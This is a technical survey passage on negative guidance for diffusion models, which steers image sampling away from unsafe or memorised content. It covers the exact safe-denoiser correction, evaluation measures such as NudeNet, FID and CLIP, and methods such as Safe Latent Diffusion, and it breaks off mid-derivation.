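# Negative guidance for generative models: steering sampling away from unsafe examples by correcting the denoiser

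## How diffusion models sample, and what it means to avoid a set of examples

A diffusion model generates an image, a recording or a text by starting from random noise and removing the noise over many small steps. Image diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, learn from very large collections of pictures and can reproduce what those collections contain, including pornography, a particular painter's style and, occasionally, a single photograph almost exactly. Negative guidance is a family of methods that leave the trained model unchanged and alter the calculation during sampling to steer the result away from material marked as unwanted. Nearly all of these methods act on the model's running estimate of the clean image.

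### From data to noise and back

Training begins by spoiling data. In the notation of Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, a clean sample x becomes a noisy one by the rule

x_t = α_t x + σ_t ε

where ε is Gaussian noise, drawn afresh for every pixel, and t is the noise level. The designer chooses the numbers α_t and σ_t in advance, so that the sample is clean at t = 0 and almost pure noise at t = T. The rule also fixes the noising kernel q_t(x_t | x), the probability that x turns into x_t: a bell curve centred on α_t x with width σ_t. Nobody has to learn this kernel. Given a noisy image and any file on disk, one can simply compute how plausible it is that the file lies behind the noise, and methods that work from example files depend on this.

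Going backwards is harder, because many clean images could lie behind the same noisy one. The denoiser returns their average:

E[x | x_t] = ∫ x p(x) q_t(x_t | x) dx / p_t(x_t)

Here p(x) is the density of the data and p_t(x_t) is the density of samples at noise level t. Each clean image has a weight proportional to how common it is and how likely it is to become x_t when noise is added.

As a toy example, suppose the data consist of two numbers, −1 and +1, equally common, and α_t stays at 1. The denoiser is then tanh(x_t / σ_t²). At noise level σ_t = 2, a noisy sample at −0.5 gives an estimate of −0.12, close to the midpoint, because either number could easily have produced it. At σ_t = 0.5, the same sample gives −0.96. With images, the estimate likewise starts as a blurred average over many possible pictures and gets close to a single picture late in sampling.

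In practice a network learns to predict the noise ε from x_t, with a penalty on the squared error, and the best prediction under that penalty is the average noise given x_t. Tweedie's formula turns this into a clean estimate. As Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, state it,

α_t E[x | x_t] = x_t + σ_t² ∇ log p_t(x_t)

The last term, the gradient of the log density, is the score. It points in the direction in which noisy samples become more probable fastest. The ideal noise prediction equals the score multiplied by −σ_t, so a network with noise prediction ε_θ supplies

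E[x | x_t] ≈ (x_t − σ_t ε_θ(x_t, t)) / α_t

Flow matching, used in some newer image models, trains the network to predict a velocity instead, the direction and speed at which a sample should move between data and noise. On the simplest schedule, x_t = (1 − t) x + t ε, the velocity v is the average of ε − x, and the clean estimate is x_t − t v. Lai and colleagues prove that noise, score, clean estimate and velocity can be converted into one another at every noise level, so a correction derived for the denoiser can be converted algebraically for use in flow models. This equivalence holds for ideal predictors, but trained networks make errors. Computing the clean estimate from the predicted noise involves dividing by α_t, which magnifies errors early in sampling, when α_t is small.

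### One sampling step

A sampler starts from pure noise and works down through the noise levels. One widely used deterministic sampler, DDIM (short for denoising diffusion implicit models), takes each step as follows:

x_{t−1} = α_{t−1} x̂ + σ_{t−1} ε̂

Here x̂ is the clean estimate and ε̂ = (x_t − α_t x̂) / σ_t is the corresponding noise estimate. The sampler splits the current image into these two estimates, then mixes them again with slightly less noise. The older DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models) sampler adds fresh randomness at every step, but it also needs x̂. Kim and colleagues therefore write the step as x_{t−1} = Solver(x_t, t, x̂) for either sampler. The solver works the same way wherever x̂ came from, and negative guidance supplies a corrected x̂. Some methods edit the noise prediction instead, which is equivalent by Tweedie's formula.

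In the toy case, let −1 be the unwanted value. A safe denoiser, meaning one trained only on the rest of the data, would return +1 for every noisy sample. Suppose a sample starts at −0.5 and the noise level drops from 2 to 1.5. With the ordinary estimate, the sample moves to −0.41 and will end at −1. With +1 as the estimate, it moves to −0.125, and the next step, down to noise level 1, takes it to +0.25. The small corrections at each step add up. A real model doesn't come with a safe denoiser, but the safe denoiser can be written exactly in terms of the ordinary denoiser and an unsafe denoiser, which is the one a model of only the unwanted data would have.

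### Guidance by a prompt

The idea of altering x̂ during sampling comes from work on making images match their prompts more closely. In classifier-free guidance, training replaces the prompt c with a blank some of the time, typically in a tenth of cases, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without it. The sampler then uses

x̂ = E[x | x_t] + λ (E[x | x_t, c] − E[x | x_t])

At λ = 0 this formula ignores the prompt, at λ = 1 it gives the ordinary prompted estimate, and above 1 it extrapolates past that estimate. By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets is proportional to the gradient of log p_t(c | x_t), the direction that makes the noisy image fit the prompt better. An earlier technique, classifier guidance, took this gradient from a separate classifier that had to be trained on images at every noise level.

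The better fit usually comes with less variety, and each step now needs two predictions from the network. Lai and colleagues also point out that samples steered by such added terms do not, in general, follow the reweighted distribution that motivates the formula. Negative prompting, which replaces c with a description of the unwanted content and subtracts the direction instead of adding it, has the same problem.

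### What to avoid, and how to specify it

Kim and colleagues give the cleanest definition of success. They divide all possible images into safe and unsafe ones, cut the unsafe part out of the data distribution and scale up the rest, so any two safe images keep the same relative odds. A sampler that produced a grey square for every prompt would avoid unsafe images but fail this definition, because it would not preserve those odds. Many concepts have no sharp boundary, so *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Takagi and Sugiyama, 2026) uses a graded target, in which an image becomes rarer the more likely it is to belong to the unwanted class.

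No one can write down that division for every possible image, so users have to indicate it indirectly. The easiest way is with a prompt. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of seven terms for nudity, and any model built for classifier-free guidance can turn such a list into a denoiser without further training. But a prompt requires that words exist for what the user wants to avoid, and that someone thinks of them. Kim and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a prompt about Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings, and it reproduced the style of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, although the prompt named neither the painter nor the painting.

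A reference set is a finite collection of files to avoid, which removes the need to describe them in words. In the Munch case it held four versions of the painting. Takagi and Sugiyama note that a reference set is often the only option for copyrighted or memorised items, because the model has no conditional prediction for "this particular file". A generated image will almost never match a reference pixel for pixel, so the files must represent a region around them, and the method must define what counts as near. The right size for that region depends on the purpose. Preventing a model from copying a photograph requires a small region, but avoiding explicit images requires a large one, because a few hundred examples must represent all the explicit pictures that are not in the set.

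The third option is a classifier that scores how likely an image is to be unwanted. It can generalise beyond its examples, and it can be trained on ordinary clean images if the sampler applies it to x̂ instead of the noisy x_t. In the usual form, this adds computation because the sampler has to backpropagate the classifier's gradient through the denoising network at every step. Choi and colleagues consider one such method poorly suited to real-time use because of its overhead.

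Published work has three typical aims. Avoiding explicit and violent images gets the most attention, partly because automatic detectors for them exist. Suppressing a copyrighted style is harder to score because one painter's style must disappear while other painters' styles remain. Choi and colleagues used both a vision-language model and 30 human participants to judge this. Preventing the reproduction of memorised training data has the clearest definition of failure, but according to Kim and colleagues, there is no standard quantitative measure for the privacy side.

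Developers can also intervene at other stages. They can filter the training data, which addresses the cause but requires retraining whenever the list of unwanted material changes. They can change a trained model's weights, by fine-tuning or by editing selected matrices directly. This is called concept erasure, and it can unintentionally damage other abilities. They can screen prompts, but attackers write prompts that produce forbidden images without containing any suspicious words. Or they can check each finished image and withhold the bad ones, which works as well as the detector does and leaves the user without an image. Negative guidance acts between these last two stages, while the image is being generated. Kim and colleagues present it as an addition to such filters and suggest reusing the filters' training data as reference sets. Negative guidance gives no protection once the weights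 are public, because anyone who runs the model can leave the correction out.

### Measuring the result

Safety is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of outputs that an automatic detector marks as unsafe when the model is given prompts built to defeat safeguards. For nudity, the detector is generally NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts. Kim and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both count an image as unsafe when its NudeNet score exceeds 0.6. For violence and other disturbing content, the detector is often a classifier called Q16. The prompts come from published collections such as Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion.

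Even with the same detector and threshold, rates from different papers may not be comparable. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a rate of 0.797 on the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts that Kim and colleagues used, and between 0.895 and 0.926 on the three versions that Choi and colleagues used. On MMA-Diffusion the two papers nearly agree, at 0.962 and 0.949. Other papers use a different threshold or a different definition of nudity. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) also uses a threshold of 0.6 but counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies as nudity, so an image of a swimmer on a beach could count as a failure.

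NudeNet both misses nudity and raises false alarms, as a manual review of 1,800 detections in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found. The false alarms matter most when a defence works fairly well, because they can then make up much of the remaining detections. In *VisualErase* (2026), NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45 gave attack success rates of 19.5% and 30.5% on two sets of images in which a stricter check, for recognisable anatomy, found no nudity. On its own validation images, the stricter check raised no false alarms but missed four of 19 true cases. *TEA* (2026) regraded images from the newer model FLUX.1-dev with LlavaGuard, which judges a whole picture against a safety policy. After concept erasure, the rate was well below 1% on two prompt sets but still 16.46% on Ring-A-Bell, which is too high to attribute to NudeNet's sensitivity to skin.

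Chance also distorts the rate, as does using the same detector to build and evaluate a method. Every image depends on its random starting noise, and *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) compared one starting noise per prompt with twenty. For the erasure method RECELER, the failure rate rose from 3.5% (7 of 200 images) to 6.3% (251 of 4,000). The same paper keeps its main evaluation separate from the detector that guided its training, because a method should not be evaluated with the detector used to train it. A milder form of this problem affects Kim and colleagues, who used NudeNet with a threshold of 0.6 both to choose their 515 reference images for nudity and to evaluate the outputs.

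A low rate is also compatible with a ruined picture. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that a low flag rate does not establish that the requested scene is still there, which is why papers report quality measures alongside. The commonest is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. It passes two sets of images through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, summarises each set of outputs by its mean (μ and ν) and covariance matrix (A and B), and computes

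FID = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(A + B − 2 (A^{1/2} B A^{1/2})^{1/2})

A lower FID means the generated images are closer to a reference set, which differs between the papers. Kim and colleagues compare 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real photographs from the COCO collection, so their FID measures realism, and the unmodified model scores 25.04. Choi and colleagues compare with the unmodified model's own images, so their FID measures how much the safeguard changed the output. An FID of 36 in the second paper therefore can't be compared with one of 25 in the first.

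*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) describes a substantial bias in FID when there are few samples, and *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that this bias can differ between models and so reverse their ranking. FID also relies on features from a network trained for recognition, and *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) observes that such networks learn to disregard texture and sharpness, which people notice. Nor does FID measure whether an image matches its prompt.

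To check how well images match their prompts, researchers use the CLIP score, the similarity that the CLIP network assigns to an image and its caption. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores about 31 on COCO captions, and most safeguards change that by a point or two. Because these captions are harmless, the score mainly measures how much a safeguard degrades ordinary use, not whether an attacked prompt still produces its harmless content. CLIP scores also don't reliably match human judgments. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025), which proposes a rival measure, shows cases where FID and CLIP both rank images differently from people. A weighted sum of the two, tuned on COCO, ranked images correctly 30% of the time on a second collection of human preferences, worse than either measure alone.

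## The exact correction: a safe denoiser from a data denoiser and an unsafe one

Kim and colleagues proved the exact relation between the safe denoiser, the unsafe denoiser and the data denoiser (the one an ordinary trained model provides). The proof uses little more than Bayes' rule.

### Splitting the average

Let Z_safe be the share of the data that is safe and Z_unsafe the share that is unsafe, so that the two add up to 1. The data distribution is then a mixture of two parts:

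p(x) = Z_safe p_safe(x) + Z_unsafe p_unsafe(x)

Adding noise preserves the mixture, because the noising kernel applies the same rule to every clean image. At noise level t,

p_t(x_t) = Z_safe p_safe,t(x_t) + Z_unsafe p_unsafe,t(x_t)

For a given noisy sample, the second term's share of the total is the unsafe posterior, the probability that the clean image behind the noise is unsafe:

u(x_t) = Z_unsafe p_unsafe,t(x_t) / p_t(x_t)

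The data denoiser averages all the clean images that could lie behind x_t. One can take this average in two stages, first within each group and then across the groups in proportion to their probabilities. Writing E_data, E_safe and E_unsafe for the three denoisers at the same x_t,

E_data = (1 − u) E_safe + u E_unsafe

Solving for the safe denoiser gives

E_safe = (E_data − u E_unsafe) / (1 − u)

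Since 1/(1 − u) equals 1 + u/(1 − u), this is the same as

E_safe = E_data + β* (E_data − E_unsafe), with β* = u / (1 − u)

The weight β* is the unsafe odds, the probability that the image is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe. Kim and colleagues write it in terms of the noisy densities, as Z_unsafe p_unsafe,t(x_t) / (Z_safe p_safe,t(x_t)). The three estimates lie on a straight line, with E_data between the unsafe and safe estimates. The correction follows this line from the unsafe estimate through E_data to the safe one, and β* sets how far past E_data it goes.

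The formula looks like classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed, but its weight β* depends on the noisy sample and has one correct value at each step. In classifier-free guidance, the user picks the guidance strength λ and usually keeps it fixed.

The same rule holds for scores. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, start from the fact that the noisy safe density is proportional to p_t(x_t) (1 − u(x_t)). Taking the gradient of the logarithm produces the ordinary score plus ∇ log(1 − u), and the chain rule turns that extra term into −β* ∇ log u. By Bayes' rule, ∇ log u is the unsafe score minus the ordinary one, so

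∇ log p_safe,t = ∇ log p_t + β* (∇ log p_t − ∇ log p_unsafe,t)

The same weight β* applies to scores, noise predictions and velocities. Each of these is the clean estimate rescaled, plus a multiple of x_t, and the correction keeps the same form under that conversion because its two multipliers, 1 + β* and −β*, add up to 1. For a flow model, the rule is therefore v_safe = v + β* (v − v_unsafe).

Koulischer and colleagues checked the score version on a one-dimensional mixture of bell curves, where they could compute the posterior exactly. Steering away from one peak with the exact weight gave the same result as steering towards all the others. A negative prompt with a constant weight missed the target distribution altogether, though they caution that the failure could be less complete in higher dimensions.

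### A worked example

Suppose the data again consist of −1 and +1, but now −1 is safe and makes up 90% of the data, while +1 is unsafe and makes up 10%. Let α_t = 1 and σ_t = 1, and let the noisy sample be x_t = 0.5.

The sample lies 0.5 from the unsafe value and 1.5 from the safe one, so the noising kernel favours the unsafe value by a factor of exp((1.5² − 0.5²)/2) = e, about 2.72. The prior odds are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9 against unsafe. Multiplying the two gives β* ≈ 0.302, which corresponds to an unsafe posterior of about 0.232. The data denoiser returns 0.768 × (−1) + 0.232 × 1 ≈ −0.536, and the unsafe denoiser returns +1, as it does for every x_t. The corrected estimate is

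−0.536 + 0.302 × (−0.536 − 1) = −0.536 − 0.464 = −1

which is the only safe value in the data. Repeating the calculation for the same x_t at other noise levels gives:

| Noise level σ_t | Weight β* | Data denoiser | Correction | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.143 | −0.750 | −0.250 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.302 | −0.536 | −0.464 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 6.07 | 0.717 | −1.717 | −1 |
| 0.25 | about 987,000 | 0.999998 | −1.999998 | −1 |

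### The weight during sampling

In pure noise, x_T is almost equally likely to have come from any clean image, so β* equals the prior odds, Z_unsafe / Z_safe. Koulischer and colleagues expect the unwanted class to usually be rare, which makes the exact correction weak early in sampling. It strengthens only once the sample starts to resemble that class.

With a text prompt, however, the relevant prior is the share of unsafe images among outputs for that prompt. On MMA-Diffusion, 96.2% of the images from unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 are unsafe. For a prompt with that share, the odds of an unsafe image are about 25 before sampling begins. For a harmless prompt that leads to nudity once in a thousand images, the odds are about 0.001, so no constant weight suits both prompts.

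As the noise falls, the weight β* comes to depend mostly on where the sample is. In the example at σ_t = 0.5, a sample at +0.5 has a weight of 6.07 and a sample at −0.5 has a weight of 0.002. Close to unsafe data, β* grows without limit as the noise vanishes. The correction stays finite because the difference between the data and unsafe denoisers shrinks as fast as the weight grows. The product of the weight and this difference is always u (E_safe − E_unsafe), whose size can't exceed the distance between the safe and unsafe estimates.

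That cancellation is fragile because the correction multiplies any error in the data denoiser by 1 + β*. In the table, an error of 0.001 becomes 0.007 at σ_t = 0.5 and almost 1,000 at σ_t = 0.25, although the data range only from −1 to +1.

A correctly steered sample seldom gets into this position. The average of β* over samples from the safe distribution equals the prior odds at every noise level, because the safe density in the denominator of β* cancels against the density used for averaging. In the example this average is 1/9, so at any given noise level at most about one correctly steered sample in a hundred can have a weight above 11. Very large weights mostly arise when a sampler has already strayed because its steps were coarse, its earlier corrections were wrong or the correction started late.

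### The distribution that the samples follow

Using E_safe at every step amounts to running a model trained only on the safe data. If the denoisers and the solver are exact, the finished samples follow p_safe, the data distribution conditioned on being safe. Kim and colleagues target this distribution.

Rejection sampling is a cruder way to sample from the same distribution. It generates images with the unmodified model until one passes a safety check. If the check is perfect, it returns a safe image x with probability p(x)/Z_safe, which is p_safe(x).

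Among all distributions that never produce an unsafe image, this one changes the original model least. The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p), the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over samples from the new distribution q. If q has no unsafe outputs, every x in that average is safe, and for safe images p(x) = Z_safe p_safe(x). Substituting this gives

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_safe) − log Z_safe

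The second term is the same for every such q, and the first is zero only when q is p_safe. The smallest possible change is therefore −log Z_safe, which is −log(1 − unsafe share). *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) sets out this result for language models under any yes-or-no constraint, and the argument doesn't depend on the output being text. The paper also connects the result to the number of draws rejection sampling needs. Z_safe is the sampler's acceptance rate, so the average number of draws is 1/Z_safe, and this minimum KL divergence is the logarithm of that number.

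If 10% of outputs are unsafe, the minimum divergence is 0.105 and rejection needs an average of 1.11 draws per accepted image. At 96.2% unsafe, the divergence is 3.27 and rejection needs about 26 draws. Kim and colleagues measured 3.18 seconds per image for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a consumer graphics card, so an acceptable image would take about 84 seconds on average if every prompt had the same unsafe share. If the shares vary, the average wait per prompt is longer, and a prompt with no safe outputs would keep the sampler running forever. The exact correction also fails for such a prompt, because there is no safe distribution to steer towards and β* is infinite. For every other prompt, it would produce a sample from the safe distribution in a single run.

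Forbidding unwanted choices one step at a time does not in general give the conditioned distribution. Kim, Thonet and colleagues consider a language model that must never write the word "bad". Removing the word at every step and rescaling the other words' probabilities enforces the ban, but openings that nearly always lead to "bad" remain as common as before, whereas conditioning would make them rarer. The unsafe posterior avoids this distortion because it concerns the finished image, so the correction can begin while the sample is still mostly noise.

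### Too little weight and too much

Kim and colleagues tested the formula on two-dimensional data with a marked unsafe region, using half the exact weight, the exact weight and twice the exact weight. According to the caption of their figure, half the weight left some samples in the unsafe region. The exact weight kept samples out of it while still covering the whole safe area. Double the weight also kept them out, but emptied the safe area next to it. (The main text of the paper matches the panels to these outcomes differently, but the caption agrees with the theorem.)

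The one-dimensional example suggests why. With x_t = 0.5 and σ_t = 1, half the weight gives an estimate of −0.768, which falls short of the safe value of −1. Double the weight gives −1.464, which no weighted average of −1 and +1 can equal. The errors are larger when the sample is almost certainly unsafe. Half the weight then gives 0, midway between the two values, and double the weight gives −3. In an image model, an estimate that far outside the data may not correspond to any natural picture.

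### What has to be true for the result to hold

The theorem requires every image to be either safe or unsafe. That is a strong requirement for a category such as disturbing content, but the algebra also works with degrees. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no label with a score between 0 and 1, in a version of the theorem for text. The unsafe posterior becomes the average score of the clean items that could have produced the noisy one, and the derivation is otherwise unchanged. An item with a score of 0.3 counts as 30% unsafe, so the resulting distribution keeps it at 70% of its former weight before rescaling. Borderline material therefore becomes rarer without disappearing. Takagi and Sugiyama's graded target adds a strength setting to the same idea.

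Knowing the odds is a harder requirement. The numerator of β* involves only unsafe images, but the denominator requires a sum over every safe image in the training data at every sampling step. Kim and colleagues point out that this is infeasible for Stable Diffusion, which learned from billions of images. They therefore replace β* with an estimate from the reference set, multiplied by a constant that the user tunes. Yusuf and colleagues make the same replacement in their earlier text method and say that it removes the theoretical guarantee. Their version of the theorem is exact only when the weight equals the posterior unsafe odds, and they don't guarantee that it does in practice.

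Assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP, Kim, Thonet and colleagues prove that for some efficient language models that generate one token at a time, and some easily checked constraints, no efficient model of the same kind reproduces the conditioned distribution exactly. Their proof uses a model that generates a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, with a constraint that accepts only correct solutions. An efficient model that matched the conditioned distribution would reveal which puzzles are solvable. The theorem does not cover diffusion models, but it is a reason to doubt that an exact weight can always be computed efficiently.

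The two input denoisers must also be accurate. The data denoiser is a trained network with errors, which large correction weights magnify. The unsafe denoiser must average over unsafe images in the same proportions as the model's own data, which a hand-picked set of examples may not match.

Conditioning a prompted model on safety requires a data denoiser, an unsafe denoiser and odds that all refer to the same prompt. When Kim and colleagues combine their method with prompt guidance, they correct the prediction made without a prompt and then add the guidance term separately. The theorem covers the corrected prediction but not its sum with the guidance term. The odds with a prompt can also differ enormously from the odds without one, because unsafe images may be rare in the data as a whole and still dominate the outputs for an adversarial prompt. The tuned constant also has to compensate for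 that difference.

### A related rule from signed densities

Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, arrive at a closely related weight without starting from a partition. They take a distribution p₊ to promote and a distribution p₋ to suppress, which may overlap, and subtract one from the other:

p_sign(x) = (1 + k) p₊(x) − k p₋(x)

Here k is a positive number that sets the strength. The total is always 1, but p_sign can be negative in places, so it need not be a probability distribution. Liao and colleagues nevertheless insert it into the usual velocity formula for a flow model and obtain

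v = v₊ + w (v₊ − v₋), with w = k r / (1 + k − k r)

where r is the density ratio p₋,t(x_t) / p₊,t(x_t) at the current noise level. To compare this with the theorem, let p₊ be the whole data distribution, p₋ its unsafe part and k the prior odds Z_unsafe / Z_safe. Then p_sign equals p_safe, and w simplifies to β*. The safe denoiser is thus the special case in which the subtraction removes the unsafe part completely and leaves nothing negative.

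The more general rule also shows the effect of misestimating the prior odds. Suppose that 10% of the data is unsafe, so the correct k is 1/9. With k = 1/18, the signed density is positive everywhere, and the flow produces 5% unsafe samples. With k = 2/9, the signed density has a mass of −0.1 on the unsafe images and 1.1 on the safe ones, which no sampler can fully reproduce. Liao and colleagues prove that, under regularity assumptions, almost no trajectory that starts from noise enters a negative region. The trajectories also miss a "buffer region" of positive density whose mass equals the negative mass, here 0.1 out of 1.1. Overestimating the odds by a factor of two would therefore lose about one safe image in eleven. As in the two-dimensional test, an underestimate leaves unsafe samples and an overestimate loses safe ones near the boundary, although changing k does not rescale β* by a constant.

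The buffer arises because w becomes infinite where the signed density reaches zero, and the flow near that surface points back towards the positive side. A computer takes finite steps and could jump across the surface, so Liao and colleagues set a minimum value for the denominator and optionally cap w. Their proof applies to the exact dynamics, without these safeguards.

They estimate the density ratio either by training a classifier to tell noisy samples of p₊ from noisy samples of p₋, or by updating the ratio along each trajectory from the two velocities. On two-dimensional mixtures, where the true ratio is known, both estimates produced samples that looked much like those from the true ratio, although the ratio updated along the trajectory drifted slightly towards the end.

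Overlapping distributions are useful against memorisation because the model's whole distribution is meant to resemble the training set, so the training set can't serve as the unsafe part of a partition. Liao and colleagues instead let p₊ be a pretrained ImageNet model and p₋ the individual training images, and subtract a multiple of p₋ from p₊. Copying is rare under random sampling, so for each class tested they generated 50,000 images and kept the 600 starting noises that had led closest to a training image. They compared their method, Signed Rectified Flow, with SPELL, which pushes samples out of a fixed radius around each protected image. In one class, the most similar 5% of results were nearly the same distance from the training data under both methods. In the general quality test, Signed Rectified Flow had an FID of 2.03 and SPELL 7.41.

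For nudity, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium into a safe branch and an unsafe branch, so this version of the method requires training. Guidance away from the unsafe branch lowered the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell from 15.19% with the safe branch alone to 6.33%. These rates match 12 and 5 images out of 79, the number of Ring-A-Bell prompts in Kim and colleagues' tests, so the difference may be as few as seven images.

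## Negative prompts: fixed weights and weights that follow the evidence

The exact correction needs an unsafe denoiser and the unsafe odds. A negative prompt provides a rough version of the unsafe denoiser but not the odds. Methods built on negative prompts differ mainly in what they use in place of the odds, which ranges from a constant to an estimate that changes at every step.

Negative prompts became popular because image models handle negation badly. According to Koulischer and colleagues, Stable Diffusion almost always adds a mustache when asked for a nineteenth-century gentleman without one. Many image generators therefore offer a second text field, where the user can write "a mustache" and the sampler steers away from it.

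### A fixed weight

Let ε(x_t) be the noise prediction without a prompt and ε(x_t, c) the prediction with the negative prompt c. With a constant weight η, the rule is

ε̂ = ε(x_t) − η (ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t))

Most software uses a shortcut, which Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, describe as the common implementation. The negative prompt takes the place of the blank prompt in classifier-free guidance, so that with a user's prompt y,

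ε̂ = ε(x_t, c) + λ (ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t, c))

This needs two network predictions instead of three. It can be rearranged as the prompted prediction plus (λ − 1) times its difference from the negative prediction, so λ controls both how closely the image follows the prompt and how strongly the sampler pushes away from c. At λ = 7.5, a usual setting for Stable Diffusion, the repulsion has a weight of 6.5 whatever the image contains.

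Because noise predictions are multiples of scores, the first rule corresponds to sampling from a density proportional to

p(x)^(1+η) / p(x | c)^η

By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to p(x) / p(c | x)^η, which becomes very large where the unwanted concept is very unlikely. Its integral may be infinite, in which case it cannot be normalized into a probability density.

Suppose the data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unwanted class follows a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 0.25. The logarithm of the ratio is then, up to a constant,

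−(1 + η) x² / 2 + 2η (x − 1)²

and the coefficient of x² is (3η − 1)/2. For η below 1/3 the result is a bell curve with mean −4η/(1 − 3η) and variance 1/(1 − 3η). At η = 0.3 that already means a mean of −12, twelve standard deviations from the centre of the data. From η = 1/3 upwards the ratio has an infinite total, so no such distribution exists.

Conditioning on "not c" avoids this problem. If the unwanted class makes up 10% of the data, the safe density is (p(x) − 0.1 p(x | c)) / 0.9. This is positive everywhere because the posterior probability of c never exceeds 0.39. Removing the unwanted class changes the distribution only slightly, leaving a mean of −0.11 and a variance of 0.96.

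A sampler with a fixed weight still returns finite numbers because its samples don't generally follow this density. If α_t stays at 1 and sampling starts from very high noise, neither η = 0.3 nor η = 1 brings an exact deterministic sampler close to the safe distribution. With η = 0.3, its samples have a mean of −0.52 and a standard deviation of 1.23. With η = 1, where no density exists, they have a mean of −2.42 and a standard deviation of 2.

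The fixed-weight rule can push weakly near the unwanted class and strongly far from it. On clean data in this example, it adds η(3x − 4) to the score. This is −η at x = 1, the centre of the unwanted class, and −10η at x = −2, where the class has practically no members. With the exact weight, the push is −0.49 at x = 1 and less than a millionth in size at x = −2. Koulischer and colleagues show the same problem in two dimensions with three data points. They add that natural images are not so neatly separated and that negative prompts have proved useful in practice, so the toy example exaggerates the problem.

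Still, the reversal visibly affects images. When Koulischer and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2 a prompt for a medieval feast and the unrelated negative prompt "kids playing football", the fixed weight removed all the people from the feast. Choi and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, where the same fixed weight is often too weak on prompts written to defeat safeguards.

### A weight for every element

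An early attempt to vary the weight came from Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. Their sampler makes three noise predictions at each step: one without a prompt, one with the user's prompt y, and one with a text S that lists 20 unwanted things, from "hate" to "cruelty". It combines them as

ε̂ = ε(x_t) + λ [ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t) − μ ⊙ (ε(x_t, S) − ε(x_t))]

where ⊙ means multiplication element by element. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, a grid of numbers called a latent, and each number gets its own weight:

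μ = min(1, s |ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t, S)|) if ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t, S) is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise

The original paper prints "max" instead of "min", but its text describes a factor clipped at 1, and Koulischer and colleagues restate the rule with "min". The reasoning is that where the user's prompt and the unwanted text lead to similar predictions, the picture is probably heading towards unwanted content. Because the weight is local, the sampler can cover a body without changing the room around it.

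The rule measures similarity only crudely. The recommended scales s are so large that the weight is nearly all or nothing. At s = 1,000, a difference of 0.001 already gives the full push. The rule also compares the signed difference with the threshold, so an element where the prompted prediction lies far below the unwanted one gets the full push, although the two predictions disagree there.

The sampler limits changes to the picture in two more ways. During a warm-up of several steps, it applies no correction so that the overall composition can form. It then adds momentum, a fraction of a running average of earlier corrections, so elements it keeps pushing in the same direction move faster. The average also builds up during the warm-up.

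To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues searched a public gallery for images related to hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sex, shocking content and illegal activity, and collected 4,703 prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion. They generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. Only exposed genitalia counted as nudity. FID here compares images generated from ordinary COCO captions with real photographs.

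| Method | Warm-up steps | Scale s | Threshold | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Fixed negative prompt | – | – | – | 18% | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
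| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 9% | 18.76 |

The paper concludes that negative prompting mitigates less well than guidance, but this is true only of the two stronger guidance settings. The medium setting does no better than the plain negative prompt, so its advantage must be that it changes the image less. The maximum setting may be better than it looks, since the detectors also flag roughly 9% of harmless images. In a user study, about 63% of judgements rated the guided image at least as good in quality as the original. That includes ties, so it doesn't show that people preferred the guided images.

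Ordinary users' prompts are also an easier test than attacks. Choi and colleagues found that the medium setting performed almost the same as no defence on prompts designed to produce nudity.

### Estimating the odds from the sampler's own steps

Koulischer and colleagues return to the exact rule in a method called Dynamic Negative Guidance. With u for the unsafe posterior,

ε̂ = ε(x_t) − λ₀ · u/(1 − u) · (ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t))

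When λ₀ = 1, the weight equals the unsafe odds. If the image is unrelated to the negative prompt, u and the correction should both fall towards zero.

To estimate u without a classifier, the method treats each sampling step as a piece of evidence. A DDPM sampler draws x_{t−1} from a bell curve whose centre depends on the predicted noise. Let m be the centre that the model proposes without a prompt, m_c the centre with the negative prompt, and s_t the width of both curves. After the draw, one can compute how likely it was under each curve. Bayes' rule then gives

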